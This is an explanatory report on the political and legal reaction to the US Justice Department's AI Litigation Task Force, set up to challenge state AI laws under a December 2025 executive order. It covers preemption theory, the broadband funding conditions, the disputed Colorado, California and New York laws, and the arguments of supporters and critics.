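# Political reaction to the Justice Department's task force against state AI laws

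## The task force and the order that created it

The AI Litigation Task Force is a US Department of Justice group whose only job is to challenge state laws on artificial intelligence that the Trump administration considers inconsistent with its policy. Attorney General Pam Bondi created it on January 9, 2026, to carry out Executive Order 14365 (the "December order"), which President Donald Trump had signed on December 11, 2025. Congress had passed no general law on AI by then, and states had been passing their own. The White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), complained of over 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures. States enacted far fewer, 145 in 2025, according to a count by the tracking firm MultiState that S&P Global reported, but that was over 50% more than the year before. The administration argues that differing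 state rules slow American companies down. Opponents in both parties see its policy as a favor to those companies.

In November, Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that the department has a second AI task force, which will coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. The new group focuses on misuse of the technology, while the January task force exists to challenge state laws.

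### The memo of January 9, 2026

The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a one-page memo to all employees, created the task force. Bondi issued it 29 days after Trump's December order, which had set a 30-day deadline. Most of the memo quotes the order, and it gives little indication of strategy. It names no target state, staff lawyer or budget, and the first court cases came later.

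The task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws "inconsistent with the policy" of the December order. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), states that policy in one sentence, which commits the country to "global AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". Six months later, Fortune (2026) described the targets as state laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". In the order, however, the phrase describes the federal framework that Trump wants, and it sets no threshold against which a state legislature could check a bill.

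A judge cannot strike down a state law merely because it conflicts with a president's policy. The policy guides which laws the task force targets, but the task force needs a legal ground to win in court. Bondi listed three: the law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, existing federal regulations override it, or it is "otherwise unlawful", a catch-all that the December order leaves to "the Attorney General's judgment".

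The attorney general or a designee chairs the task force. The associate attorney general, the department's third-ranking official, is vice chair. Members come from the offices of the deputy attorney general, the associate attorney general and the solicitor general (who represents the government before the Supreme Court), and from the Civil Division, which handles much of the government's non-criminal litigation. The attorney general may add others. Bondi no longer holds that office. *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws* (Charles, 2026) referred to Blanche as attorney general in September 2026, so he can now chair the task force or designate someone else to do so.

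The task force must also consult four White House advisers "from time to time" about state laws that deserve a challenge. They are the special advisor for AI and crypto, the president's assistants for science and technology and for economic policy, and the White House counsel. CBS News, in *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, singled out David Sacks, then the special advisor, a Silicon Valley venture capitalist who had publicly defended the December order. The memo gives the advisers no vote, but the December order mentions the special advisor's post in all six of its operative sections, which range from the choice of lawsuits to the drafting of federal legislation.

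### Preemption and the dormant Commerce Clause

Preemption is the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. For example, a 1978 federal statute forbids states to regulate airline fares, so a court would set aside a state cap on the price of a flight. Federal regulations can have the same force, but generally only where Congress has authorized an agency to issue them and to displace state rules.

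In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, Bullock (2025) doubted that this ground would apply to many of the laws the administration dislikes, because there was so little federal AI regulation for them to conflict with. Bullock added that a company facing heavy costs under a state law that federal rules plausibly override could sue without the Justice Department's help. As far as Bullock knew, no company had yet done so over the best-known state AI laws.

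The dormant Commerce Clause is a doctrine that courts inferred from Congress's constitutional power over commerce between states. It bars states from discriminating against interstate commerce or burdening it unduly, even where Congress has not acted. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), the Supreme Court rejected Arizona's attempt to make growers pack Arizona cantaloupes inside the state. It held that even a law with only incidental effects on interstate commerce fails if the burden is "clearly excessive" relative to the local benefits.

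State AI laws mostly treat local and outside companies alike, so a challenge to them has to rely on that balancing test. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made this argument in September 2025, saying that proposals such as New York's were unlikely to deliver the safety they promised. Bullock called the argument legally dubious. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let stand a California law restricting the sale of pork, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that policy choices of this kind usually belong to the people and their elected representatives. A judge who threw out an AI safety law for doing too little good would be making that kind of choice. The doctrine works better against laws that favor local companies, and Bullock thought a state would probably lose if it put heavy duties on out-of-state developers and exempted its own.

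All of this has to go through a court because an executive order is a president's instruction to executive branch officials, not a law. Congress can override state AI laws by passing a statute, but the president generally cannot do so alone, and the December order does not claim to. Every state AI law in force when Trump signed the order was still in force the next day. The law firm Baker Botts similarly warned companies that a state law's place on the Commerce Department's planned list of disfavored laws would not invalidate it. Invalidating a law would take a lawsuit and an injunction, perhaps years away, and the firm advised companies to keep complying with the California and Texas rules in the meantime.

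### The rest of the December order

The list of state AI laws is the part of the December order most closely tied to the task force. Trump gave the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026 to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identifies "onerous" ones and those the task force should look at. It must at least cover laws that make AI models alter their "truthful outputs" and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The list matters more for funding than for the task force, which does not have to wait for it and has a mandate covering any state AI law inconsistent with the order's policy.

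Congress created the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) grant program in 2021 to extend high-speed internet access. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs it. After the administration rewrote the program's rules in 2025, only about half the money was going into building networks. The other $21 billion or so is called non-deployment funding, and the December order makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for it "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

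Bullock concluded that no one knows who would win a lawsuit over withholding BEAD money for goals unrelated to broadband. Congress set a formula for dividing the money, and Bullock found nothing in the statute that lets NTIA withhold it for such goals. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled against the Transportation Department for attaching immigration conditions to its grants. But NTIA has more legal protection, because the BEAD statute exempts its decisions under the program from the general law on administrative procedure. In suits under the statute, a court can overturn those decisions essentially only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. The threat of losing the money may sway states even without a ruling, especially smaller rural states that want it. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) says the threat influenced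 Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills.

Beyond broadband, the December order requires agencies to review their discretionary grants, which make up over a quarter of the roughly one trillion dollars a year that Washington gives state and local governments. They must decide whether they can withhold money from states that enact conflicting AI laws, unless those states sign a binding agreement not to enforce those laws during the grant period. The review has no deadline. Bullock expected most grants to be unaffected, because Congress never contemplated using them this way.

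Two regulators have assignments as well:

- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones. Its governing statute covers telecommunications services, which AI is not. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a firm supporter of preemption whom Bullock quotes, thought success "highly unlikely".
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. The theory is that a state law against biased results can push a model into giving false ones, which then deceive the customer. Bullock could find no case in which the FTC had used the ban against a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

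Finally, two of the president's advisers had to write a recommendation to Congress for a uniform federal framework that would preempt conflicting state laws. The recommendation has no legal effect unless Congress enacts it.

Little of this arrived on time. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), published on April 24, reported that the Commerce list, the BEAD rules and the FTC statement had all missed the March 11 deadline. The recommendation to Congress had come out in March as a four-page set of priorities. The missing list also delayed the FCC, whose 90 days start only when Commerce publishes it. On BEAD, Roth (2026), in *Statement by Assistant Secretary Roth on NTIA's Approach*, had cited an "extraordinary level of interest and feedback". The delay affected guidance on both how states could spend the $21 billion and which states might be ineligible for it, according to Broadband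 Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In September, NTIA put some of the money toward a new bidding round and left other uses to a future update, according to Neenan (2026), in *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*. At the end of that month, states were still waiting to learn how they could use all of the money, according to Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*.

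The FTC voted 2-0 to propose a statement, with public comments due by July 31, 2026. The proposed statement names Colorado's AI law as one that federal law would override where the two conflict.

### What the exceptions cover

The December order lists protected subjects, and this list drew much attention online. It covers child safety, AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), state governments' purchase and use of AI, and "other topics as shall be determined".

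These exceptions, in section 8(b) of the Federal Register text, apply only to "the legislative recommendation" to Congress. Section 3, which sets up the task force, and section 5, on funding, have no exceptions, and Bondi added none in the memo. As written, the order and memo would therefore allow the task force to sue a state over a child safety law.

Some right-leaning commentators thought it unrealistic to expect the task force to challenge child safety laws, because officials would use their discretion to leave them alone. Bullock was less sure. "Child safety" is a broad label, and legislators could recast many of the laws the White House most dislikes to fit under it, so the administration has a reason not to promise blanket immunity. The exception is decent evidence of what the administration prefers, but it does not bind the lawyers who choose the cases.

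### The main state laws in dispute

California has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). But most of the argument concerns a few laws in five states.

- **Colorado:** a 2024 law told developers and users of AI in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how automated decisions treat groups of people.
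- **California:** the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to write and publish safety protocols.
- **New York:** the RAISE Act, which the governor signed days after the December order, puts similar safety and incident-reporting duties on large developers.
- **Texas:** a 2025 law forbids people to build or deploy AI with the intent to cause certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or discriminating unlawfully.
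- **Utah:** a 2024 law makes businesses disclose, in some situations, that a customer is dealing with generative AI.

Colorado's law is the only state law named in the December order, in which Trump says that it "may even force AI models to produce false results". Bullock considered the law "a pretty bad law" but rejected that charge, because it bans only discrimination that is already unlawful and does not require false outputs.

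The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* gives February 1, 2026, as the Colorado law's effective date, but the state's legislature had already postponed it to June 30. By mid-July, Sequeira (2026) was describing the law as "already repealed" in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, while the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) called it "since-revised". Either way, the FTC's proposal targets a version of the law that Colorado has dropped.

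### Two failed attempts in Congress and a leaked draft

Trump turned to an executive order after Congress had twice declined to restrict state AI laws by statute. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI rules. Senate Republicans' version added $500 million to the BEAD broadband program and attached the moratorium as a condition. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, argued that it would bind every state receiving BEAD money (Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*), but Bullock read the final drafts as binding only states that accepted a share of the new $500 million. On July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from the bill.

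Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws tried again in the autumn to pass one, this time through the annual defense bill. Faegre Drinker's *Potential Challenges to State AI Laws* (2025), a law firm briefing dated November 24, reported that the White House was working with Republican lawmakers to add it to the bill. Congressional leaders left it out of the final text in December.

By the time of that briefing, a draft executive order had leaked and the White House had reportedly put it on hold. Big technology companies had welcomed news of the draft, while consumer advocates and lawmakers from both parties had condemned it. Trump then signed nearly the same text on December 11. Bullock compared the two versions and found that they differed mainly in tone. The draft had criticized California's SB 53 by name, dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk,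 and blamed such laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". The signed order dropped all of this and added the references to child safety. Bullock therefore lowered the chance that SB 53 would become a target from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". Both versions included the task force, the list of onerous laws and the funding conditions, so criticism of those provisions from November 2025 applies equally to the signed order, but criticism of the draft's remarks on catastrophic risk does not.

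## What supporters said

Supporters made most of their public case for the task force in December 2025, before Bondi created it in January. A draft of the order leaked on November 20, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Trump and Sacks defended the plan in posts on December 8, three days before the signing, and trade groups and think tanks responded in the days after the signing.

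### What the January launch added

The launch added very little to the order's arguments. The Department of Justice memo gives three reasons for the task force, all of which Bondi copied, with footnotes, from the order's opening section: American leadership in AI promotes security and "dominance across many domains", companies must be free to innovate, and a patchwork of 50 regimes makes compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". Bondi left out two other complaints about state laws in the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2025): that they force ideological bias into AI models, and that they sometimes regulate beyond state borders. She gave no cost estimate and no example of a company that a state law had held back.

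CBS News went back to a December post by Sacks for another supportive comment. Sacks wrote that the order would help the government resist "the most onerous and excessive state regulation", which is nearly the order's own wording.

Columnists continued to quote the order later in 2026. In National Review's *Trump Is Correct*, Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute praised the White House for lobbying against state AI bills and reprinted three paragraphs of the order to explain why. Aiden Buzzetti, president of the conservative Bull Moose Project, also quoted the order in The Blaze's *States should work with AI, not against it*. He added that state and city leaders who do not understand machine learning may hinder it by accident, for instance by restricting the use of old, anonymized data to train algorithms, though he named no state or city that had done this.

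### The patchwork argument

Sacks gave the fullest defense of the order on December 16, in an interview with the conservative radio host Hugh Hewitt, which The Hugh Hewitt Show's *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI* (2025) transcribes. Combined with his earlier post and Trump's remarks, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI services cross state lines.
2. Each state is adding its own duties.
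3. A company that operates nationally must meet all of them, or build to the strictest.
4. Large companies can afford this and start-ups cannot.
5. American AI therefore slows down, and China catches up.

Supporters said that the country needs one national standard and that the federal government should fight the worst state laws until there is one.

AI services do cross state lines. Sacks gave the example, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) quoted, of a model "developed in state A, trained in state B, inferenced in state C" (that is, run there to answer users) and delivered over the internet. He also claimed that the Constitution's framers meant to reserve such activity for federal regulation. That is a legal opinion, and a disputed one after the Supreme Court's pork ruling.

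States are also adding duties, but the number of bills supporters cite overstates how many sets of rules a model developer has to follow. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, reported that at the signing Sacks counted over 1,000 bills in state legislatures, over 100 of them already passed, with a quarter coming from California, New York and Illinois. By MultiState's count, the figure for laws passed was, if anything, low. But most bills die, and CBS News cited a Brookings Institution finding that most of those proposed in 2025 were protections against misuse, such as limits on deepfakes and requirements to tell people they are talking to a chatbot.

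Supporters said a company would have to satisfy every state at once, which was partly true and partly a prediction. Trump said companies could not succeed if they needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states", but none of the five main state laws in dispute requires a company to get a state's approval before it releases a model. Sacks was more careful and talked about paperwork. He took the reporting rules in California's SB 53 and "multiplied by 50", which gave 50 regulators with their own definitions and deadlines. When he spoke, California had such a law and New York's governor was about to sign one.

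Sacks was right that state AI legislation would grow. Fortune reported in June 2026 that states had introduced more AI bills than the year before, and that a bill awaiting the Illinois governor's signature would require developers of large models to have safety protocols. The Illinois bill borrowed from the California and New York laws. When states copy each other, filings still multiply, but the laws contradict each other less than Sacks predicted.

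Sacks chose a bad example when he predicted that state AI laws would harm start-ups. He told Hewitt that big technology companies "can always afford to comply" with rules like SB 53, while start-up founders would get tangled up in them. But a start-up that builds a product on another company's model generally has nothing to file under either SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Colorado's 2024 law fits his argument much better, because it also covered companies that merely used AI. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) described the order as the result of months of lobbying led by OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz. That effort is a little odd if large companies can comply so easily, though they may still dislike a cost they can afford.

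### Competition with China

Supporters cited competition with China throughout the campaign for the order. "It is pass/fail versus China," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters at the signing. Trump said President Xi Jinping did not have to coordinate 50 states, according to Fischler's *Trump signs order to block states from regulating AI*. In the White House fact sheet, Trump predicted that without one federal standard "China will easily catch us".

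Sacks told Hewitt that a lost lead would be hard to win back. The technology that attracts the most outside developers wins, he said, because their apps lock users in. He argued that if China built the larger ecosystem, the world would run on Chinese technology and absorb Chinese values. He put the economic stakes first and the military stakes, including drones and missile defense, second.

This argument depends on predictions that state rules will slow American companies enough to matter and that the delay will be hard to reverse. Sacks also told Hewitt that the United States was ahead, and Trump wrote in a December 8 post that it was beating all countries. By their account, the state laws then on the books had not ended that lead. The supporters' case therefore has to rest on future laws, or on laws like Colorado's that had yet to take effect.

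Michael Solon, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, went further in the New York Post, writing that China has "no restrictions at all impeding development", as summarized in The Week's *Trump vs. states*. That is wrong, because since 2023 China has required security assessments and registration for chatbots that could influence public opinion. If China has an advantage here, it is a single national regulator, and Trump seemed to want something similar. He asked for "a central source of approval", which he said could also disapprove. Sacks told Hewitt that he leaned toward letting existing agencies handle AI in their own fields rather than creating a new one.

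Even if every prediction were correct, the supporters' conclusion would depend on a value judgment they mostly treated as obvious, that staying ahead is worth giving up whatever protection the state laws provide.

### One state ruling the rest

Supporters also argued that large states could set AI law for the whole country, and they aimed much of this argument at Republicans reluctant to weaken their own legislatures. Sacks told Hewitt that California's laws become the law for everyone because nearly all the major AI companies are there. He said red-state governors cannot stop that and called Trump "the only elected official in America who can protect the red states".

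Other supporters made the same point but differed on who might set the national rules. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it the "Sacramento effect" in *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets* and quoted an earlier warning from Trump that "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules". Andreessen Horowitz's policy team named Texas and Florida alongside California and New York as states that could set them. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, told reporters that the standard might come from California or the European Union, according to The Spokesman-Review. A light federal law would keep California from setting the standard, but American companies selling in Europe would still have to follow European rules.

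Kevin Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas, made the argument on democratic grounds. *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act* (Frazier, 2025) complains that congressional inaction subjects 300 million Americans to laws "enacted without their consent". Frazier argues that Congress should govern how companies build AI, while states may govern how people use it. Frazier's *Trump AI Executive Order Protects Americans From Tower Of Babel Approach* makes a comparison with cars, saying that a state may set speed limits, but California should not stop people in Montana from driving trucks with V8 engines.

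The argument that California's law could become the national standard in practice is stronger than the patchwork argument, because it requires only one strict state with a large market. But the two are in tension. If companies everywhere follow California's law, they have one set of rules, and the objection is that California wrote them. Both arguments can be partly true, since a company could design its model for the strictest state and still have to file reports in many states. Sacks made both in the same answer without saying which problem he thought was bigger.

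The White House's conduct also weakened the claim that it was protecting red states. Strain's column cites a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had lobbied against AI bills in at least six Republican-led states, including Florida and Utah. A White House official called the conversations routine. A critic in Compact concluded that the administration's talk of blue states had been a pretext, since its first major target was a red state. Strain thought the lobbying was "absolutely" right, which is consistent with opposing a patchwork of state laws but not with objecting only to California's.

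### Ideological bias

The order's only example of ideological bias is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. The fact sheet said, without citing a bill, that both Colorado and California were considering making companies "insert left-wing ideology in their programming".

Colorado's law covered unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment, so a company could face liability for a system that applied the same rule to everyone but produced unequal results. It is reasonable to worry that a developer might respond by adjusting accurate outputs until the results even out. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, argued that the law would in effect add a diversity oversight layer to every algorithmic system. Nobody could check in December 2025 whether companies would have responded by adjusting outputs, because the law was not yet in force.

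Trump and Sacks both used a more vivid example, "black George Washington", a reference to Google's Gemini, which had generated pictures of historical figures with inaccurate ethnicities. In the post quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2025), Sacks said that "ideological meddling" like Colorado's had caused this. The example doesn't work, because Google released that image generator in February 2024, before Colorado passed its law, and no state made Google generate such pictures.

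Solon wrongly claimed that California requires all AI models to be "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" or face a $1 million fine. In SB 53, that phrase describes the goals of a planned public computing cluster. The fine applies to large developers that break the law's safety and transparency rules.

Sacks's use of the ideology argument makes more sense as an appeal to conservatives. Some Republican states wanted their own laws against political bias in AI. He called that "a worthy goal" but said such laws would do little while California had more market power. Bondi dropped the argument from her memo, but by April 2026 the department was leading with it in court against Colorado, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported.

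### Acting before Congress does

The order presents the task force as a stopgap "until such a national standard exists". R Street called the order a welcome short-term measure, and The American Spectator's *AI is Facing Death by 50 State Regulatory Cuts* called it a first step that Congress had to complete.

Supporters disagreed about how much the order did. White House staff secretary Will Scharf said at the signing that it would ensure AI could operate "within a single national framework". Five days later Sacks told Hewitt, correctly, that the order "is not the preemption itself" but a roadmap to it, and that the Justice Department could already challenge state laws. Frazier likewise called the task force "overdue, but far from an overreach", because it only makes certain lawsuits a higher priority for the attorney general. This is a good answer to the charge that Trump seized a new power,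 but it also means that the task force can do nothing for supporters that an ordinary team of department lawyers could not.

The appeal to congressional inaction is harder to defend because Congress had twice declined to block state AI laws. Supporters could reply that this is not the same as endorsing every one of them. Still, their favorite precedent was the internet of the 1990s, and Solon's *Democrats Will Strangle AI with Woke Rules* gives a central place in its account of that precedent to the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which Congress passed.

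The administration may also no longer want a new statute. In June 2026 the White House said it was "eager to work with partners" to enact its framework. In September Charles reported that Attorney General Blanche opposed new AI laws, citing existing regulations. If Blanche meant federal laws too, it is unclear when the stopgap would end.

Sacks said the task force would be "selective" because the administration wanted to win. He thought its best arguments would come from the First Amendment, which Bondi's memo does not mention, and then from interstate commerce. In the summer of 2025, the department had asked the public to identify state laws that harm the national economy, and many respondents named AI rules. R Street suggested that the task force start with those rules.

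Sacks also promised that the administration would leave child safety laws alone, and told Hewitt that the order lists the areas it will not challenge. The National Education Policy Center correctly objected that the order's exceptions do not bind the task force. Frazier, like Sacks, mistakenly treated them as if they did. Sacks's promise may well be sincere, but it rests on his word.

### Supporters who wanted another route

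The trade groups were more enthusiastic about a national standard than about lawsuits. NetChoice's *President Trump Defends America From AI Red Tape Patchwork* applauded the order and offered to help defend the First Amendment. TechNet, which represents technology executives, complained of a "maze of conflicting and unworkable requirements". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) said that fragmented laws could deprive small businesses of tools they need. None of these three statements mentions the task force, and all three look to Congress for a lasting solution. In a response quoted in Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting 'cumbersome' state AI regulation* (2025), the Information Technology Industry Council offered to help write the legislative recommendation.

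Some who agreed with the order's goal had reservations about the order itself. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics called 50 sets of technical rules "self-sabotage", but wanted states to keep their full role in consumer protection, fraud, privacy and criminal law. R Street warned federal agencies not to use the order to expand their own powers. Solon, though enthusiastic, called it a "jerry-rigged solution at best", because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce.

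The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump's AI order* contained the sharpest criticism from this side. The libertarian group wanted Congress to block state rules and do little else. It argued that the order "does not so much deregulate AI as federalize it", and that a later progressive administration could use a federal disclosure standard to control what models say. This objection should worry supporters more than the usual ones because it accepts their views on regulation, and a later president with California's politics would inherit the federal powers meant to override that state's rules.

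Others feared that there would be no rules at all. The Fox News opinion piece *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence* accepted the danger of a patchwork of state laws but warned of a "regulatory vacuum" if the order scared states off and Congress did nothing. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* also granted that 50 sets of rules create compliance problems, but faulted the administration for offering no workable alternative. By June 2026 the House had a draft alternative from a Republican and a Democrat, which TechNet welcomed as a way to avoid "a patchwork of conflicting state regulation".

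## What opinion writers and campaign groups said against it

Critics, like supporters, made most of their arguments before the task force existed. Campaign groups issued statements when the draft order leaked, when Trump announced on December 8 that he would sign an order, and the day after he signed it. The task force's launch in January drew less comment. Bondi's memo contained little for critics to attack that was not already in the order. The newsletter Progressives for AI responded the week after the launch, describing a fight over "whether the tech community can be held accountable".

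Opinion writers and campaign groups mainly charged that the policy rewards Trump's donors, takes government lawyers away from other work, contradicts Republican talk of states' rights, removes protections without replacing them, and scares states out of legislating even where the department would lose in court. Some oppose any override of state AI laws, while others would accept a federal law that overrode them and object only to the lawsuits and funding threats.

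### Favors for donors

The most common charge was that the order served donors. Demand Progress, a progressive group, made it in the title of a press release three days before the signing, *AI Executive Order a Giveaway to David Sacks & Big Tech* (2025). After the signing, UltraViolet Action (2025), a women's rights group, said that the only winners were Trump's "wealthy donors in the tech sector". Sacha Haworth, who directs the Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, said the White House listens only to chief executives "who fund ballrooms", a reference to corporate donations for Trump's new White House ballroom.

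Robert Weissman, co-president of the watchdog group Public Citizen, gave more detail in a statement on Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Weissman said that technology companies had paid toward Trump's inauguration and the ballroom, that an AI investor was driving policy from inside the White House, and that the industry had spent at least $1.1 billion on campaign contributions and lobbying during and since the last election cycle. That total covers political spending in general, so it does not show how much went into fighting state AI laws. A month earlier, when the draft leaked, Weissman had described the spending slightly differently, saying the companies got "a fabulous return on a very modest investment".

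Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI newsletter Transformer, had better evidence of influence. Common Dreams reported in November that Hashim had pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz spent months promoting its interstate commerce theory, which the leaked draft then adopted. This suggests that officials listened to the firm, but it does not show that money was the reason, since the theory was useful to an administration that already wanted fewer rules.

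In a response to the signed order included in The Week's roundup, Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee called Trump's AI policy "Silicon Valley First". Lee argued that Sacks and other wealthy investors care whether the states or Washington regulate AI because they want no regulation that might cut into profits, and are betting on "paralysis at the federal level" to avoid it. If he is right, we would expect the industry to resist any federal law that imposes real duties. The evidence is mixed. Trade groups did ask Congress for a national standard, and TechNet welcomed the House draft in June 2026, but they may still have been hoping for a weak law.

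Stan (2026) made a related argument in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, published in September. Stan's main example was a super PAC that OpenAI's president helps fund and that wants state AI laws preempted. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.

Jeff Nesbit, who ran public affairs at five federal departments and agencies, made the most sweeping version of this argument in *The Great AI Sellout*, published by the online outlet The Contrarian in the days after the signing. Nesbit described both the December order and the Genesis Mission, a federal program to train scientific AI models on government research data, as gifts to a select group of donors. Nesbit also asked whether, with an investor like Sacks in charge, the government was regulating AI companies or acting as their venture capital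 firm. The question about conflicts of interest is fair, but Nesbit does not connect any particular donation to either decision.

The strong form of the charge is true only if the money or the access changed what Trump did. Supporters can reply that companies give to politicians who already agree with them, and that Trump would have wanted light regulation anyway. Records of donations and meetings can show who had the opportunity to influence the order, but they can hardly show what Trump would have signed without those donations and meetings. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that people with a financial stake in the outcome helped shape the policy, while people who rely on the state laws had no comparable access.

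### Lawyers taken from other work

Critics said much less about the demands on the Justice Department's resources. Aalok Mehta came closest in *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington policy institute, the day after the signing. Mehta expected the lawsuits and funding threats to "unproductively consume both federal and state resources". In November, the Tech Oversight Project (2025) had complained that taxpayers would fund a panel of "unelected bureaucrats" to choose the targets. Neither named a case that the department would have to drop.

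Bondi's memo could support a stronger version of this objection. She drew the members from existing offices and announced no new money, so their work on the task force takes time from their other duties. Civil Division lawyers who work on Colorado's AI law, for example, will have less time to defend federal agencies in court and pursue companies that defraud the government.

The criticism that lawyers are being diverted from other work holds only if the task force takes up enough of their time for that work to suffer, and if that work matters more than the AI suits. A few lawyers working part-time would make no visible difference to a department of this size. People who disagree about the state laws will also disagree about which work matters more, because anyone who thinks these laws threaten a whole industry will think the suits justify a dozen lawyers' time.

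Supporters could add that every administration sets its own priorities, which was roughly Frazier's view, and that the department can save effort by joining suits that companies have already brought. In April 2026, for example, it joined a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenging Colorado's law. But xAI can afford its own lawyers, so critics could ask why it needed the department's help.

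Mehta's mention of state resources deserves more attention than it got. The Justice Department can choose which suits to bring and when to drop them, while a state attorney general has to defend whatever law the department challenges or let it be struck down.

### Hypocrisy about states' rights

The New Republic's *Trump Plans Shocking Order Banning States From Regulating AI*, a response to the leaked draft, carried the subtitle "Remember when Republicans pretended to care about states' rights?" Weissman said in December that the signed order overrode the federalist principles that Trump and his movement "claim to venerate". Nesbit accused the Republican Party of abandoning states' rights "the moment it inconveniences its Silicon Valley donors". The same complaint came up again in March 2026, when the White House released its recommendations to Congress and AlterNet's *Trump targets 'wrong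 villain'* reported fears among Trump's own allies that the plan would trample on the states.

Critics can show hypocrisy only if the person they accuse holds a principle that covers this case. Under most conservative accounts of states' rights, a state may govern what happens within its borders, but the Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states. Sacks could therefore say that he was defending Texas from California. No serious version of states' rights includes a right to violate the Constitution, and Harmeet Dhillon, an assistant attorney general, appealed to the Constitution when the department joined xAI's suit. According to Axios, Dhillon said that states such as Colorado were coercing companies into making products that advance a worldview "at odds with the Constitution".

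Two facts weaken this defense. Congress, which has the power to regulate interstate commerce, had refused to use it against state AI laws. The White House also lobbied against bills in Republican-led states, which did not need protection from their own legislatures. The charge therefore has some merit against the administration, but much less against Republicans in general, since almost all of the party's senators had voted to strip the moratorium from the budget bill.

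Proving hypocrisy does not prove that states should regulate AI, but Mehta also gave a reason why they should, quoting Justice Louis Brandeis's 1932 remark that a state may "serve as a laboratory" and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". Supporters of the task force argue that the rest of the country is at risk, because an experiment in California burdens every company that sells there and all their customers elsewhere. Brandeis's argument therefore works better for laws about how local employers or landlords use AI than for laws about how a company builds a model that it sells nationwide.

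### Protections removed, with nothing in their place

Trump promised a single national framework, which Nesbit called code for "no rules at all". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, observed in *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* (2025) that the order takes no specific position on AI beyond general goals such as removing barriers and encouraging adoption. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights said the order tried to disable state guardrails "without offering a viable replacement". According to Hendrix, Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that the order displaces states from "their critical role" in making AI safe and nondiscriminatory.

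Public Citizen and UltraViolet Action warned of sexual deepfakes, chatbots that lead children toward suicide, scams against older people, and algorithms that manipulate prices. Earlier, when the draft leaked, *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cited California's SB 243, the first state attempt to regulate chatbots, as an example of a state protection. The law requires companies to adopt safety protocols for their chatbots.

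This charge is true only if state laws are struck down or go unenforced and no federal law covers the same harm. Critics were mostly right about the gap in federal law, but some exaggerated it. Haworth said in November that state laws on chatbots and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material have "no federal equivalent". Congress had passed no chatbot law like SB 243, but federal law already banned much of the abuse material, and in May 2025 Congress had made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent. Nesbit also went too far in writing that the administration wanted to stop states from preventing AI fraud against seniors. Ordinary fraud laws apply whether or not the fraudster uses AI, and the task force has not been instructed to challenge them.

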